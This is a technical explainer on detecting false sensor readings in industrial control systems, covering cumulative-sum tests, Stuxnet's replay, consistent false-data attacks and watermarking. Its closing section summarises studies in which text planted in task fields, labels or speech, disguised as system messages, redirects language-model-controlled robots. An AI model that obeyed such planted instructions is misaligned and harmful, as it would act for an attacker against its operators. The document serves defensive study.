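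A chi-square test could be quicker here, since z is 144 in the first minute if σ is 0.01 m. But suppose the PLC sometimes logs the closing of the inlet one minute late. A healthy sensor then produces the same residual of 0.12 m for that minute. If staff get tired of these alarms and raise the limit to 0.15 m, the test won't detect the frozen sensor, however long the fault lasts. With the cumulative sum, the late log entry doesn't set off an alarm, because a single residual of 0.12 m raises S only to 0.10 m and normal readings then bring it back down.

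The alarm's timing also depends on how the software predicts. If it keeps adding 0.12 m to its own last prediction without using the readings, the residual grows to 0.24 m in minute 2 and triggers the alarm. However, a flow estimate that is 5% too high would put that prediction off by 0.36 m within an hour. If the software instead starts each prediction from the latest reading, the same error stays at 0.006 m, well within b. Murguia and Ruths use a Kalman filter, a standard compromise that moves each prediction part of the way towards the latest reading.

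In simulations of a chemical reactor, Cárdenas and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced false alarms exponentially but increased the detection delay only linearly. They could use high thresholds because an attack needed at least ten hours to bring the reactor to an unsafe pressure. Their settings detected attacks within a couple of hours and gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each. An attack on the small tank leaves much less time. Doubling its threshold to 0.60 m moves the alarm to minute 7, when the level is 1.84 m and the tank is 80 seconds from overflowing.

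The allowance b also means that errors of less than 0.02 m a minute never accumulate, so the test can miss attacks built to keep residuals small.

### The cost of false alarms

A site with 500 sensors that tests each one once a minute runs 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 tests a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that produces about 720 false alarms a day, or one every two minutes. If the site is attacked once a year, its staff will get roughly 263,000 false alarms for each real one, and they will probably stop checking alarms long before they have seen that many.

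Urbina and colleagues call such percentages misleading because the number of alarms depends on how often the software makes a decision. They recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms instead. "One false alarm every two minutes" and "0.1%" describe the same site, but a manager can use only the first to work out how many people it would take to deal with the alarms.

Reducing false alarms to one a day requires a rate of 1 in 720,000 tests. If the noise is Gaussian, raising the limit from 3.3 to about 4.8 standard deviations achieves this. But the largest residuals in a working plant tend to come from late log entries, maintenance and air bubbles, which don't follow a Gaussian distribution. It's therefore safer to measure the time between false alarms on several months of the plant's own data than to calculate it from the Gaussian formula.

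No plant can shut down every two minutes, and even one false alarm a day would mean 365 unnecessary shutdowns a year. Suppose instead that the site shuts down only if two separate checks on the same sensor fail in the same minute. If the checks were independent, this would cause a false alarm once in a million tests, or about 0.7 times a day across the site. That is still too often for most plants, and the real rate could be higher because a valve that opens late can make both checks fail. Requiring both failures also means that the site won't shut down in response to an attack that fails only one check.

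A single plausibility alarm therefore rarely justifies an automatic shutdown, but it can justify a step that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as calling an operator or entering a fallback mode. Cárdenas and colleagues tested one such step, in which the software replaces a suspect reading with the model's prediction. With thresholds a tenth as high, false alarms occurred, but the reactor's pressure never exceeded 2,794 kilopascals, below the safe limit of 3,000.

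### SWaT and the scores of learned detectors

Much of the experimental evidence comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but real treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, according to *PhaseNet++* (2026). *SRLR* (2025) reports that the data come from 51 sensors and actuators, and that about 12% of the data points from those four days were recorded during an attack.

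Urbina and colleagues attacked the plant by connecting a device between its PLC and its field equipment. When they reported a false high pH to keep the acid pump running, both a single-reading test and a cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. In another attack, the pump kept running after commands to stop, while its status signal showed that it had stopped. Only the cumulative-sum test detected this. Yet the vast majority of the earlier research they surveyed used single-reading tests.

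Learned detectors replace the hand-made model with one trained on normal data. In *ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o uses the plant's documents, diagrams and operating data to build a graph of which sensors and actuators affect each other. A neural network then learns to reconstruct normal readings using this graph, and readings it reconstructs badly count as anomalies. The detector's F1 score was 0.951 on SWaT and 0.883 on WADI, a water distribution testbed with 124 channels. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4o, the SWaT score dropped to 0.734.

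*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports lower scores for a different detector, 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. The WADI score is lower partly because three of that dataset's 15 attacks change readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which makes them hard to detect.

One reason to discount such scores is the choice of threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried a series of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1 score. Calculating an F1 score requires labelled attacks, which an operator about to install a detector usually doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the thresholds of the detectors they compared theirs with, so the ranking may be fair, but all the scores are best cases.

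The share of attacks in the test data matters too. In the SWaT test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 30% of the samples are anomalies, so a detector that flagged every sample would score about 0.47. Their published precision and recall imply that their detector flags 0.95% of normal samples. If attacks took up 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and the detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 9% of the samples it flagged would be real attacks, compared with 97.7% on the test set.

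Some studies also use point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. One attack in SWaT lasts about ten hours, so a detector that flagged one second in a thousand at random would flag about 36 seconds of it and get credit for all 36,000. The effect can be small. For example, *SRLR* lists one detector on a power-grid control system whose F1 score rises only from 0.34 to 0.35 with the adjustment. *PhaseNet++* leaves the adjustment out, so a fair comparison requires checking whether other detectors' scores include it. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), earlier research has shown that detector rankings can shift substantially with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure.

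The most serious problem arises when normal operation changes. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) combined the residuals of each of five detectors into a single score per moment, using essentially the chi-square formula. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On the normal parts of SWaT's test data, the same thresholds flagged 78 to 80% of all moments for the four neural-network detectors, so an operator using one of them would have had false alarms most of the day. The study doesn't identify what had changed in the plant.

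Relearning what is normal from recent data can help a detector, but it can also hide an attack. On WADI, these updates greatly improved three of the detectors. On SWaT, the ten-hour attack lasted long enough that detectors learned to treat it as normal, and several got worse at distinguishing attacks. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent prevented only some of this decline. A controller that retrains every few minutes, like the hotel forecasting model, faces the same risk.

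### Learned detectors against simpler rules

The fifth detector Shi and colleagues tested, GeCo, derives compact models of the process from normal data instead of training a large network. It flagged 1.3% of normal moments on SWaT, close to the intended 1%. It was also the best of the five at scoring attacked moments above normal ones, doing so for 89% of randomly chosen pairs, against 43 to 85% for the neural networks.

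Zhang and colleagues also tested GeCo, with a less favourable result. It had an F1 score of 0.862 on SWaT, compared with 0.951 for their own detector. The studies compared different detectors, but the way they set thresholds probably also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues used labelled attacks to help choose theirs, while Shi and colleagues used only normal data, which is closer to an operator's situation. Shi and colleagues' comparison is therefore more useful for a site that has no collection of attacks recorded on its own system.

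Simple models don't always perform better. GeCo did badly on WADI in both studies. Its F1 score there was 0.477, and in the ranking test it reached 68%, while one of the neural networks reached 89%. Urbina and colleagues found that the best type of model can also vary within a single plant. The mass balance predicted the water level so accurately that they saw no need to test other models. But pH responds in a more complicated way, and complex models fitted to data limited an attacker much better than a simple linear one did.

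Range, rate and conservation checks are a sensible place to start because an engineer can write them in an afternoon and easily explain them to an operator. A learned detector can then cover relations that nobody has written down. It should first run for several months without being able to trigger any action, while staff count its false alarms and note how it performs when the season changes or a new pump is installed.

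### Checks for a classroom

A school classroom has a thermostat, a radiator valve that reports its position, and a heat meter. The meter measures the flow of water q, in kilograms a second, and the drop in its temperature ΔT, and calculates the heat delivered in kilowatts:

P = 4.19 × q × ΔT

The numbers below are illustrative. The radiator delivers at most 6 kW. The room loses 0.1 kW for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and warming the room and its contents by one degree takes 2 kWh.

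| Check | Rule | A reading that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 5 and 35 °C | A broken sensor reads −40 °C |
| Rate of change | A rise of at most 5 °C an hour | A lamp under the thermostat lifts it from 17 to 26 °C in ten minutes |
| Frozen value | Some change over a school day with the heating on | The thermostat repeats 20.0 °C from morning to evening |
| Valve against heat meter | Almost no heat ten minutes after the valve closes | The valve reports 0% open while the meter shows 4 kW |
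| Energy balance | Cumulative sum of at most 0.5 °C | The thermostat stays near 20 °C while the room gets warmer |

The energy balance works like the tank's mass balance. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the set point is 21 °C and an attacker holds the thermostat's reading near 20 °C, adding a little noise so that it doesn't look frozen. The heat meter shows 4 kW. The room loses 2 kW, so the other 2 kW should warm it by 1 °C an hour, or 0.25 °C between readings taken every 15 minutes. With b = 0.15 °C, each reading adds about 0.10 °C to the sum, and the alarm goes off at the sixth reading. By then the room is about 1.4 °C too warm, which is uncomfortable but harmless.

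Thirty pupils give off about 2.4 kW of heat, which would warm the room by an extra 0.30 °C every 15 minutes. If the model leaves out this heat, the sum will cause a false alarm within an hour of the start of lessons. A timetable or a carbon dioxide sensor can provide information about occupancy, but the timetable then becomes another input that an attacker could falsify. For the rate check, the table limits only how fast the temperature may rise, because opening a window in January can cool the air by several degrees in minutes.

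Many buildings also have only one heat meter per circuit. If thirty rooms share a meter, one false thermostat reading barely changes the overall balance, so the software has to compare the room with its neighbours instead.

Physical checks like these would complement the network detectors that Manzella and Hastings tested on simulated building traffic. Those detectors looked for unusual packets and had no model of how heat moves through the building. On sudden false values, the best one caught 95% of the attack packets, but about a third of the packets it flagged were genuine. Even that result overstates the detectors' performance, since the researchers had tuned them on the same attack. For replayed values, the best F1 score was 0.73. A temperature replayed from last night may look ordinary in the traffic, but a physical check could catch it if it disagrees with the heat that the meter measures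 now.

### Checks for a warehouse vehicle

A warehouse vehicle can estimate its position in several ways. Wheel odometry counts wheel turns, so its error grows with distance traveled. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distances to walls and racks, and software matches them to a map. A camera under the vehicle reads codes at known positions on the floor, spaced 10 m apart in this example.

The simplest checks use the map and the vehicle's limits. A reported position inside a rack is false. If the top speed is 2 m/s and the vehicle reports its position ten times a second, two successive positions can be at most 0.2 m apart, plus a small tolerance. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes a more precise version for road vehicles. The software works out every position the vehicle could have reached from its last one, given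 the command it received. It then measures how far the reported position lies outside that set and feeds the distance into a cumulative sum. In a warehouse, this check would detect a floor code that somebody had copied and stuck down 40 m away.

Comparing the wheels with the lidar reveals errors that build up more slowly. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1.5 m/s, but an attacker has altered the lidar's output to show 1.4 m/s. In each tenth of a second, the wheels measure 0.15 m of travel and the lidar 0.14 m, a residual of 0.01 m. With b = 0.004 m and a threshold of 0.06 m, the sum grows by 0.006 m at each comparison and raises the alarm at the eleventh, after 1.1 seconds, when the two estimates are 0.11 m apart. A wheel that slips once on an oily patch and adds 0.05 m won't set off the alarm, because it raises the sum only to 0.046 m.

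The alarm doesn't show whether the wheels or the lidar is wrong, but the next floor code usually will. If the vehicle continues slowly and reads a code exactly 10 m from the last one, while the wheels have measured 10.1 m and the lidar 9.4 m, the lidar is the one to distrust. Worn tyres could explain the 0.1 m error.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the vehicles than for the tank because the vehicles run tests more often. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each running ten tests a second, runs 1,000 tests a second. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one vehicle would stop for no reason every second on average, and a stopped vehicle can block an aisle. To limit each vehicle to one false stop in 100 hours of driving, the rate can be no higher than 1 in 3.6 million.

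These comparisons usually run on the vehicle's own computer. An intruder who controls that computer can send the fleet controller a wheel count, a lidar position and a floor code that agree but are all false. The fleet controller therefore needs at least one source outside the vehicle, such as a light barrier at the end of an aisle that registers when something passes.

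## False readings that pass every check

Plausibility checks test whether a reading is consistent with physical limits, other sensors or a prediction. An attacker can pass them by falsifying all the readings so that they remain consistent. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Stuxnet's 21 seconds

The version of Stuxnet that replayed recorded readings is older than the one antivirus researchers found in 2010, a point many accounts get wrong. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, analysed a copy of the older version submitted to a malware scanning service in November 2007. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, points out that the version found in 2010 still contained the replay code but no longer ran it.

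Stuxnet attacked an Iranian plant that enriched uranium by spinning a gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges. The centrifuges broke so often that Iran built a protection system around them, in which some valves isolated a failing centrifuge and others released gas when the pressure rose. Stuxnet's code ran inside the system's Siemens controllers, between their electrical inputs and the plant's own program. It waited until the process was steady, which could take about 30 days. Then it recorded the inputs once a second for 21 seconds and replayed the recording in a loop, while it closed valves so that gas flowed in but couldn't get out. The plant's program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer had any effect. The screens in the control room showed normal operation.

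The valves that released excess gas had their own small pressure controllers, which could have opened them despite the attack. Langner thinks, though he isn't certain, that Stuxnet overwrote the controllers' calibration so that they converted every signal into a normal pressure. Editing the formula that converts a sensor's current into a water level works the same way.

The replayed readings would have passed most plausibility checks. The 21 snapshots captured all the signals at the same moments of steady operation, so the values were in range, changed at normal rates and agreed with each other. Signatures made by the PLC would also have been valid, because the readings were replaced before the PLC could sign them. The loop could still be detected because real noise almost never repeats exactly. If noise makes the last digit of each reading random, the chance that 21 readings match the previous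 21 is 1 in 10²¹. An attacker can hide the repetition by recording for a day instead of 21 seconds, or by adding fresh noise.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage the valve attack did. McDonald and colleagues write that the code allowed for five times the normal pressure, at which the gas could turn solid. Langner argues that the attackers monitored the process closely to avoid such an obvious disaster and wanted the rotors to wear out early.

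The later version of Stuxnet hid its attack without replaying recorded readings. It raised the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. During these changes it suspended the plant's control program, so the PLC's memory kept the speeds from before the attack, and any display that read this memory would have shown them. Rotor speed is normally constant, so staff would have expected an unchanging value.

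### Why a consistent lie leaves the residual unchanged

An attacker who knows how the sensors relate to each other can calculate a consistent lie instead of recording one. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described this attack for power grids, where software combines many meter readings into one estimate of the grid's state. The readings z depend on the state x and the measurement errors e:

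z = Hx + e

The matrix H contains what each meter should read for a given state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and checks the residual r = z − Hx̂. Now suppose the attacker picks any false change c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes:

r = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before, so lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help.

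For example, three sensors measure the level of one tank. H is then a column of three ones, and the best fit is the average of their readings. The true level is 2.00 m, ignoring noise.

| False sensors | Readings (m) | Average (m) | Residuals (m) | Middle value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| One | 2.00, 2.00, 2.60 | 2.20 | −0.20, −0.20, +0.40 | 2.00 |
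| Two that agree | 2.00, 2.60, 2.60 | 2.40 | −0.40, +0.20, +0.20 | 2.60 |
| All three | 2.60, 2.60, 2.60 | 2.60 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.60 |

If one of three sensors is false, it has the largest residual, so the software can identify and ignore it. If two are false and agree with each other, the residuals still trigger an alarm, but the accurate sensor now has the largest one, so software that decides by majority vote will discard the only true reading. The alarm stays silent only if all three sensors are false.

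An attacker doesn't always need to control every sensor to make false readings pass a check. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) explains that such attacks generally require coordinated control of several meters, but that the structure of H, the matrix that relates the system's state to its meter readings, can reduce the number. For example, a pipe carries 30 cubic metres an hour and splits into branches that carry 18 and 12. The main pipe and each branch have a meter, and a plausibility check compares the main flow with the sum of the branches. An attacker who changes the branch readings to 10 and 20 passes the check without touching the main meter.

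### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Detecting that something is wrong takes less evidence than working out the true state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved how many sensors an attacker can falsify, by any amount, before software can no longer recover the state. If there are p sensors, the number must always be less than half of them. For almost all systems, the maximum is

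q = ⌈p/2 − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives one false sensor out of three, one out of four and two out of five.

If half of the sensors give false readings, no calculation from the readings alone can show which half is correct. For example, if two of four sensors read 2.00 m and the other two read 2.60 m, either pair could be false.

Some systems tolerate fewer false sensors than the formula suggests. Fawzi and colleagues show that software can correct q false sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. The three flow meters do not meet this condition even for q = 1, because a change in the flow through one branch affects only two meters. If the meters read 18 and 12 on the branches and 38 on the main pipe, software could detect a false reading but not identify it, because an error in any one of the three could explain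 the mismatch.

Fawzi and colleagues also use the way a process changes over time, because a sequence of readings can distinguish states that look the same at a single moment. After n readings, where n is the number of state variables, further readings don't increase the number of false sensors the system can tolerate. Calculating this tolerance for a particular plant with p sensors may require checking up to 2ᵖ matrices, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 sensors.

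The bound is optimistic for a real plant. The proof assumes an exact linear model without noise, but in a real plant an attacker can hide small errors in the noise. The formula also treats each sensor as a separate target, but at Natanz, code in one PLC could falsify the readings from every sensor connected to it. Three level gauges that report through the same PLC protect against one broken gauge, but an intruder in the PLC can falsify all three readings at once. It therefore makes more sense to count the separate paths an attacker would have to control than to count sensors.

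### Covert and zero-dynamics attacks

In a covert attack, the attacker changes both the commands to the equipment and the readings that come back. Take the small tank from the plausibility checks, which is 2 m deep and has a floor area of 2 square metres. Both its valves should be shut, but the attacker opens the inlet and lets in 0.004 cubic metres a second. The level rises by 0.12 m a minute, and the attacker subtracts that rise from the level reading and sets the flow reading to zero. A tank that starts at 1.00 m overflows after 8 minutes and 20 seconds, while the residual stays at zero.

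A covert attack is harder to expose than a replay because its false readings respond to what staff do. If a suspicious operator opens the outlet for a minute, a replay keeps showing the recorded levels. In a covert attack, the reported level falls by the expected amount because the attacker subtracts only the water that was secretly added. But the attacker needs an accurate model of the plant and control of every relevant command and reading. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that their own detectors can't limit an attacker with this much control.

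A zero-dynamics attack changes only the commands. The attacker chooses changes whose effects on the sensors cancel out while some unmeasured part of the process moves towards danger. Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower tank, and only the lower tank has a level sensor. Pump 1 sends 20 litres a minute into the lower tank, and pump 2 fills the upper one. The upper tank is 1.0 m deep with a floor area of half a square metre, and it drains at 10 litres a minute for each metre of water in it. Pump 2 normally delivers 5 litres a minute, which keeps the water in the upper tank at 0.5 m.

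The attacker raises pump 2 to 15 litres a minute. As the upper tank fills, it drains faster into the lower tank, so the attacker slows pump 1 to match and keeps the lower tank's total inflow at 25 litres a minute. The upper tank overflows after about 35 minutes, while the sensor in the lower tank shows no change. Every reading is genuine, recent and true, so neither authentication nor better protection of that sensor would help. A level sensor in the upper tank or flow meters at the pumps would expose the attack.

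*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* demonstrates attacks of this kind, along with replays, on a laboratory process with four tanks. These attacks are harder on a working plant, because the cancellation has to be accurate and the attacker can't predict every disturbance, such as a customer suddenly drawing more water.

### A slow attack on the tank

An attacker who controls only one sensor can't keep the residual at zero but can keep it small. On the small tank, an AI controller holds the level at 1.00 m by adjusting the inlet. The attacker lowers the reading by an extra 0.02 m every minute, and the controller compensates by letting in 40 litres a minute more than flows out. The reading therefore stays at 1.00 m while the true level rises by 0.02 m a minute.

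Each minute the software predicts 1.02 m from the flow meters and receives 1.00 m. The residual is 0.02 m, which equals the allowance b of the cumulative sum:

S = max(0, 0 + 0.02 − 0.02) = 0

The sum stays at zero however long the attack lasts. The tank is 2 m deep and overflows after 50 minutes. If it were deeper, the error after an hour would be 1.20 m and the true level 2.20 m.

Other checks detect the attack, at different times. One compares each reading with the value predicted from the reading half an hour earlier and the net flow since then. A flow estimate that is 5% too high can produce an error of 0.18 m over that time, so the limit on the difference is 0.30 m.

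| Check | Triggers after |
|---|---|
| Cumulative sum with b = 0.02 m | Never |
| Pressure gauge that may differ by 0.05 m | 3 minutes |
| Half-hour mass balance with a limit of 0.30 m | 16 minutes |
| Independent float switch at 1.80 m | 40 minutes |

If the attacker learns about the half-hour balance and halves the drift to 0.01 m a minute, the balance never triggers, and the tank overflows after 100 minutes instead of 50. A model-based check limits how fast the error can grow but not how large it can become. The pressure gauge and the float switch limit the total error because they measure the level itself. The gauge triggers once the error exceeds 5 cm, however long that takes.

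*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) analyses attacks that destabilise a system by falsifying only some of its sensors, without alerting the failure detector. Processes that need constant correction to stay stable, as some chemical reactors do, are more exposed to such attacks than a tank is.

### Physical watermarking

The checks described so far only observe the process. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that such passive detection can fail against an attacker who knows the model and can access some of the inputs and outputs. They propose that the defender also act on the process and watch how it responds.

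A physical watermark is a small random change that the controller adds to its commands. If the sensor readings are real, they show the effects of that change. A recording of earlier readings contains the effects of an older watermark, which don't match the new one.

Suppose that every minute the controller randomly raises or lowers the small tank's inlet flow by 0.0005 cubic metres a second as a watermark, which moves the level up or down by 0.015 m. The software takes the part of each level change that the ordinary flows don't explain, reverses its sign if the watermark lowered the flow, and averages the results. The average is about 0.015 m for real readings and about zero for replayed ones. If noise in the minute-to-minute changes has a standard deviation of 0.01 m, the averages after 25 minutes are uncertain by about 0.002 m for real readings and 0.004 m for replayed ones, so the software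 can tell them apart.

Deliberate fluctuations make control less precise. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes how a designer can give up some control performance for a higher probability of detection. The water tank can tolerate a level that wanders by a few centimetres and a valve that will wear out sooner because it makes 1,440 extra movements a day. The fluctuations would have been much harder to justify at Natanz, where Langner describes the centrifuges as extremely sensitive to rises in pressure. Detection also takes longer in slow processes. A classroom controller that takes a reading every 15 minutes would need more than six hours for 25 comparisons.

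Watermarking is a good defence against replay but a poor general test of whether a reading is true. It works only if the attacker can't predict the random changes or read them from the commands in time to imitate their effect. An attacker who sees each command and has a good model can calculate the right response, as in a covert attack. The programs that generate and check the watermark also have to run outside any PLC the attacker controls. A watermark doesn't expose the slow drift on the tank either, because the attacker subtracts a growing error from real readings, which still contain the watermark's effect.

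### Sensors on separate paths

The pressure gauge detects the slow drift in three minutes only if the attacker can't also falsify its readings. A different type of gauge wired to the same PLC protects against a board under the roof but not against malicious code in that PLC. To protect against both, the gauge needs its own route to the software that compares the readings, such as a second PLC and a separate cable or radio link.

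Paths that look separate on a drawing may still share a weakness. If one engineer's laptop programs both PLCs, an intruder on the laptop can alter both. A shared password or a supplier with remote access to both devices creates the same risk. Identical equipment also makes the attacker's work easier. At Natanz, the attack would have produced alarming values on other pressure sensors, so the attackers had to falsify those as well. According to Langner, they could reuse the same method because the sensors used the same products and logic.

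An attacker can also take control of the software that compares the readings and suppress the alarm. A float switch avoids this if it cuts power to the inlet pump without relying on software. To defeat it, an attacker has to reach the switch, its wiring or the pump's electrical supply, which usually means visiting the site.

People can also provide an independent check. When the later version of Stuxnet slowed 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and sped them up again, the sound in the hall must have changed. Langner thinks experienced staff could have noticed the change if they had taken off their ear protection. A weekly dipstick reading would be a comparable check on a water tank, but it would come far too late to catch a drift that takes 50 minutes.

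### Comparing the same value at two levels

An attacker may falsify only the values shown to staff. The programmable logic controller (PLC) then uses one value while the supervisory system records another. Intruders who altered operator displays in 2026 could have caused this kind of mismatch. Comparing the two values exposes it.

Many plants can't easily make this comparison, because their databases store only some of the values and sample them less often than the controllers exchange them. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the SWaT treatment plant, over 95% of the messages that carry process values travel between controllers and never reach the supervisory records. The paper's program, PVParser, reads a copy of the network traffic and works out which bytes contain which values.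 On the links between one controller and its neighbours, it recovered 12 of the 13 values that two experts had identified.

Sheng and colleagues then tested whether the recovered values help existing detectors. In one scenario, the supervisory records looked normal while false values circulated between the controllers. A detector called PASAD had an F1 score of 0.15 with the supervisory records alone. Adding the recovered values raised it to 0.93, and checking the two levels against each other raised it to 0.99. The first valid alarm came after about 6 seconds instead of 187. The gain is large, but the researchers had to construct the attacks by combining normal recordings with values from known attacks, because the available recordings of attacks on SWaT did not include both network traffic and supervisory records matched in time. A real attack might produce less clear differences between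 the two levels.

The comparison works only if the attacker cannot falsify both copies or interfere with the traffic capture. It would probably have missed Stuxnet's replay, because the false values came from inside the PLC and everything the PLC passed on would have matched them. It also misses the board under the tank's roof, because the board falsifies the level reading before either copy is made.

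PVParser also needs unencrypted traffic. Plants that sign their messages without encrypting them, as CISA advises for most OT traffic, can still use it.

### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

Detectors are usually scored by how many recorded attacks they catch. The detection rate is zero by definition for an attacker who knows the detector and stays just below its threshold. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms, so an operator can see how much the possible damage grows as false alarms become rarer.

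For a cumulative sum with threshold T, the worst case is easy to calculate. The attacker can first use up the threshold and then add b at every reading, so the largest undetected error E after n readings is

E = T + nb

On the small tank, the threshold T is 0.30 m and b is 0.02 m. An attacker who uses the whole threshold makes the tank overflow after (1.00 − 0.30) / 0.02 = 35 minutes instead of 50, if the inlet can keep up. The float switch trips after 25 minutes. Doubling the threshold to 0.60 m to reduce false alarms shortens these times to 20 and 10 minutes. A test that checks each reading separately and allows residuals of up to 0.15 m is much weaker, because the attacker can add 0.15 m every minute and make the tank overflow in about seven minutes.

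Experiments at SWaT gave a similar result. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, and needed an error of 0.3 m to cause a spill. The single-reading test prevented a spill only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. Urbina and colleagues could prevent the spill by using a cumulative sum, with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

The acidity attack was harder to contain. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes. An undetected attacker could lower the pH that far in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, and in a little over five with the best nonlinear model. No model prevented this. The extra two minutes or so help if an automatic response can stop the acid pump in that time, but not if an operator has to drive to the site.

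The measure also shows improvements that a detection rate would not reflect. In a power grid simulation, attackers who changed the commands to a generator could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz when the controller reacted only to the current error. With the same detector, a controller that also reacted to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Changing the controller did not change the long-term effect of false sensor readings.

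The proposal is a clear improvement on F1 scores for deciding whether a detector makes a process safe, because its results are in metres or pH units, which an engineer can compare with a safety margin. A formula gives the worst attack on a cumulative-sum detector, but finding the worst attack on a neural network requires a search, and a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging attack exists. The result also depends on which sensors the attacker is assumed to control. If the attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, the possible damage is unlimited and the measure can't distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

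Real intruders are often much less careful than this attacker. A detector that limits slow drifts may still take a long time to flag a crude attack or a broken sensor, so an operator also needs to know how quickly it catches those. A sensible specification for the tank would require an alarm within four minutes if the sensor freezes while the tank is filling at 0.12 m a minute. It would also require that even a fully informed attacker who controls only the level sensor would need at least 25 minutes to raise the water to the float switch.

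## How learned controllers and language models handle false inputs

A false level reading can make a PLC run the pump at the wrong time, but it cannot give the PLC a new task, because the PLC does not treat data as instructions. This was the fourth premise behind acting on every authenticated message. The premise fails for a language-model agent, because a sentence in a work order can change what the agent tries to do. A controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't read sentences, but small errors in many of its readings can together cause a large change in its output.

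### Registers and tokens

A PLC keeps the level in one register, the set point in another and the state of valve 7 in a third. Its program sets in advance how it uses each one. If somebody writes letters into the level register, the PLC treats the bits as a number and compares it with the set point.

A language model has no such registers. Software splits the whole input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model calculates a probability for each possible next token from all the tokens before it:

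P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A language model receives the operator's order, the level reading and a technician's note as one sequence of tokens. Developers add marker tokens to separate instructions from data, and they train models to give the instructions priority. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training makes a model likely to follow them without guaranteeing it. If a note taped to a pump contains the instruction "open valve 7", the model may treat it as information about the pump room or as an order to carry out.

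Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, measured how much the effect of an attacker's text depends on which input field contains it. They used GPT-4o-mini to control household robots in a simulated kitchen. The robot's task was to put food in the fridge, and the attacker wanted it to break two objects. A plain request achieved 50% of the attacker's goals in the task field and 20% in the observation field, so the model distinguished between the fields to some extent. Disguising the request as a system message, a contamination notice or a formatted command removed most of the difference. These versions achieved 50 to 70% of the goals in either field, though each figure comes from only five runs.

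Attacks through observations were harder to carry out when they required more steps. The average success rate fell from 63% to 15% when the attacker's goal required four steps in the right order. The simulator executed nearly every harmful action the model chose, so there was little protection after the model's decision.

### Labels, speech and false scans

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) attacked a simulated mobile robot running ROS 2. The robot's camera reads a label, a language model picks a command, and other software turns the command into a speed. Each label named zone A but contained extra text meant to send the robot to zone B. Dorzhiev wrote three versions of this text and ran each 100 times on five models.

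| Model | Open request to ignore the order | Imitation system message | Imitation formatting marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n (about 4B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures with a B give each model's size in billions of parameters. The larger Llama did worse than the smaller one. Two small models never followed the open request but followed both imitations every time. Their training may have covered the obvious wording of such attacks without teaching them to separate orders from data. The rates describe only three texts, because the runs repeated each text unchanged with the model's randomness set to zero.

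Dorzhiev tested speech and false lidar scans only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs per version. In the speech test, a recognition program transcribed synthetic speech for the model. The program garbled the imitation formatting marks in one version, which had a word error rate of 92% but still succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The other two spoken versions succeeded in every run.

In the lidar test, the attacker published false scans on the robot's internal network. Software divided each scan into eight directions, described each direction in words as clear or close, and put the description into the model's instructions. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left. False obstacles in all eight directions made it stop, and so did false obstacles in every direction except straight ahead. The attack worked in all 90 runs.

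The commands looked justified because they were reasonable responses to the description the model had received. In the log, a left turn would follow a report of an obstacle ahead. A monitor that compares commands with the reported surroundings would find nothing wrong, but it might catch a speed command that an intruder had sent directly. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an intruder with this access could also send speed commands, and that ROS 2's security features would prevent both attacks.

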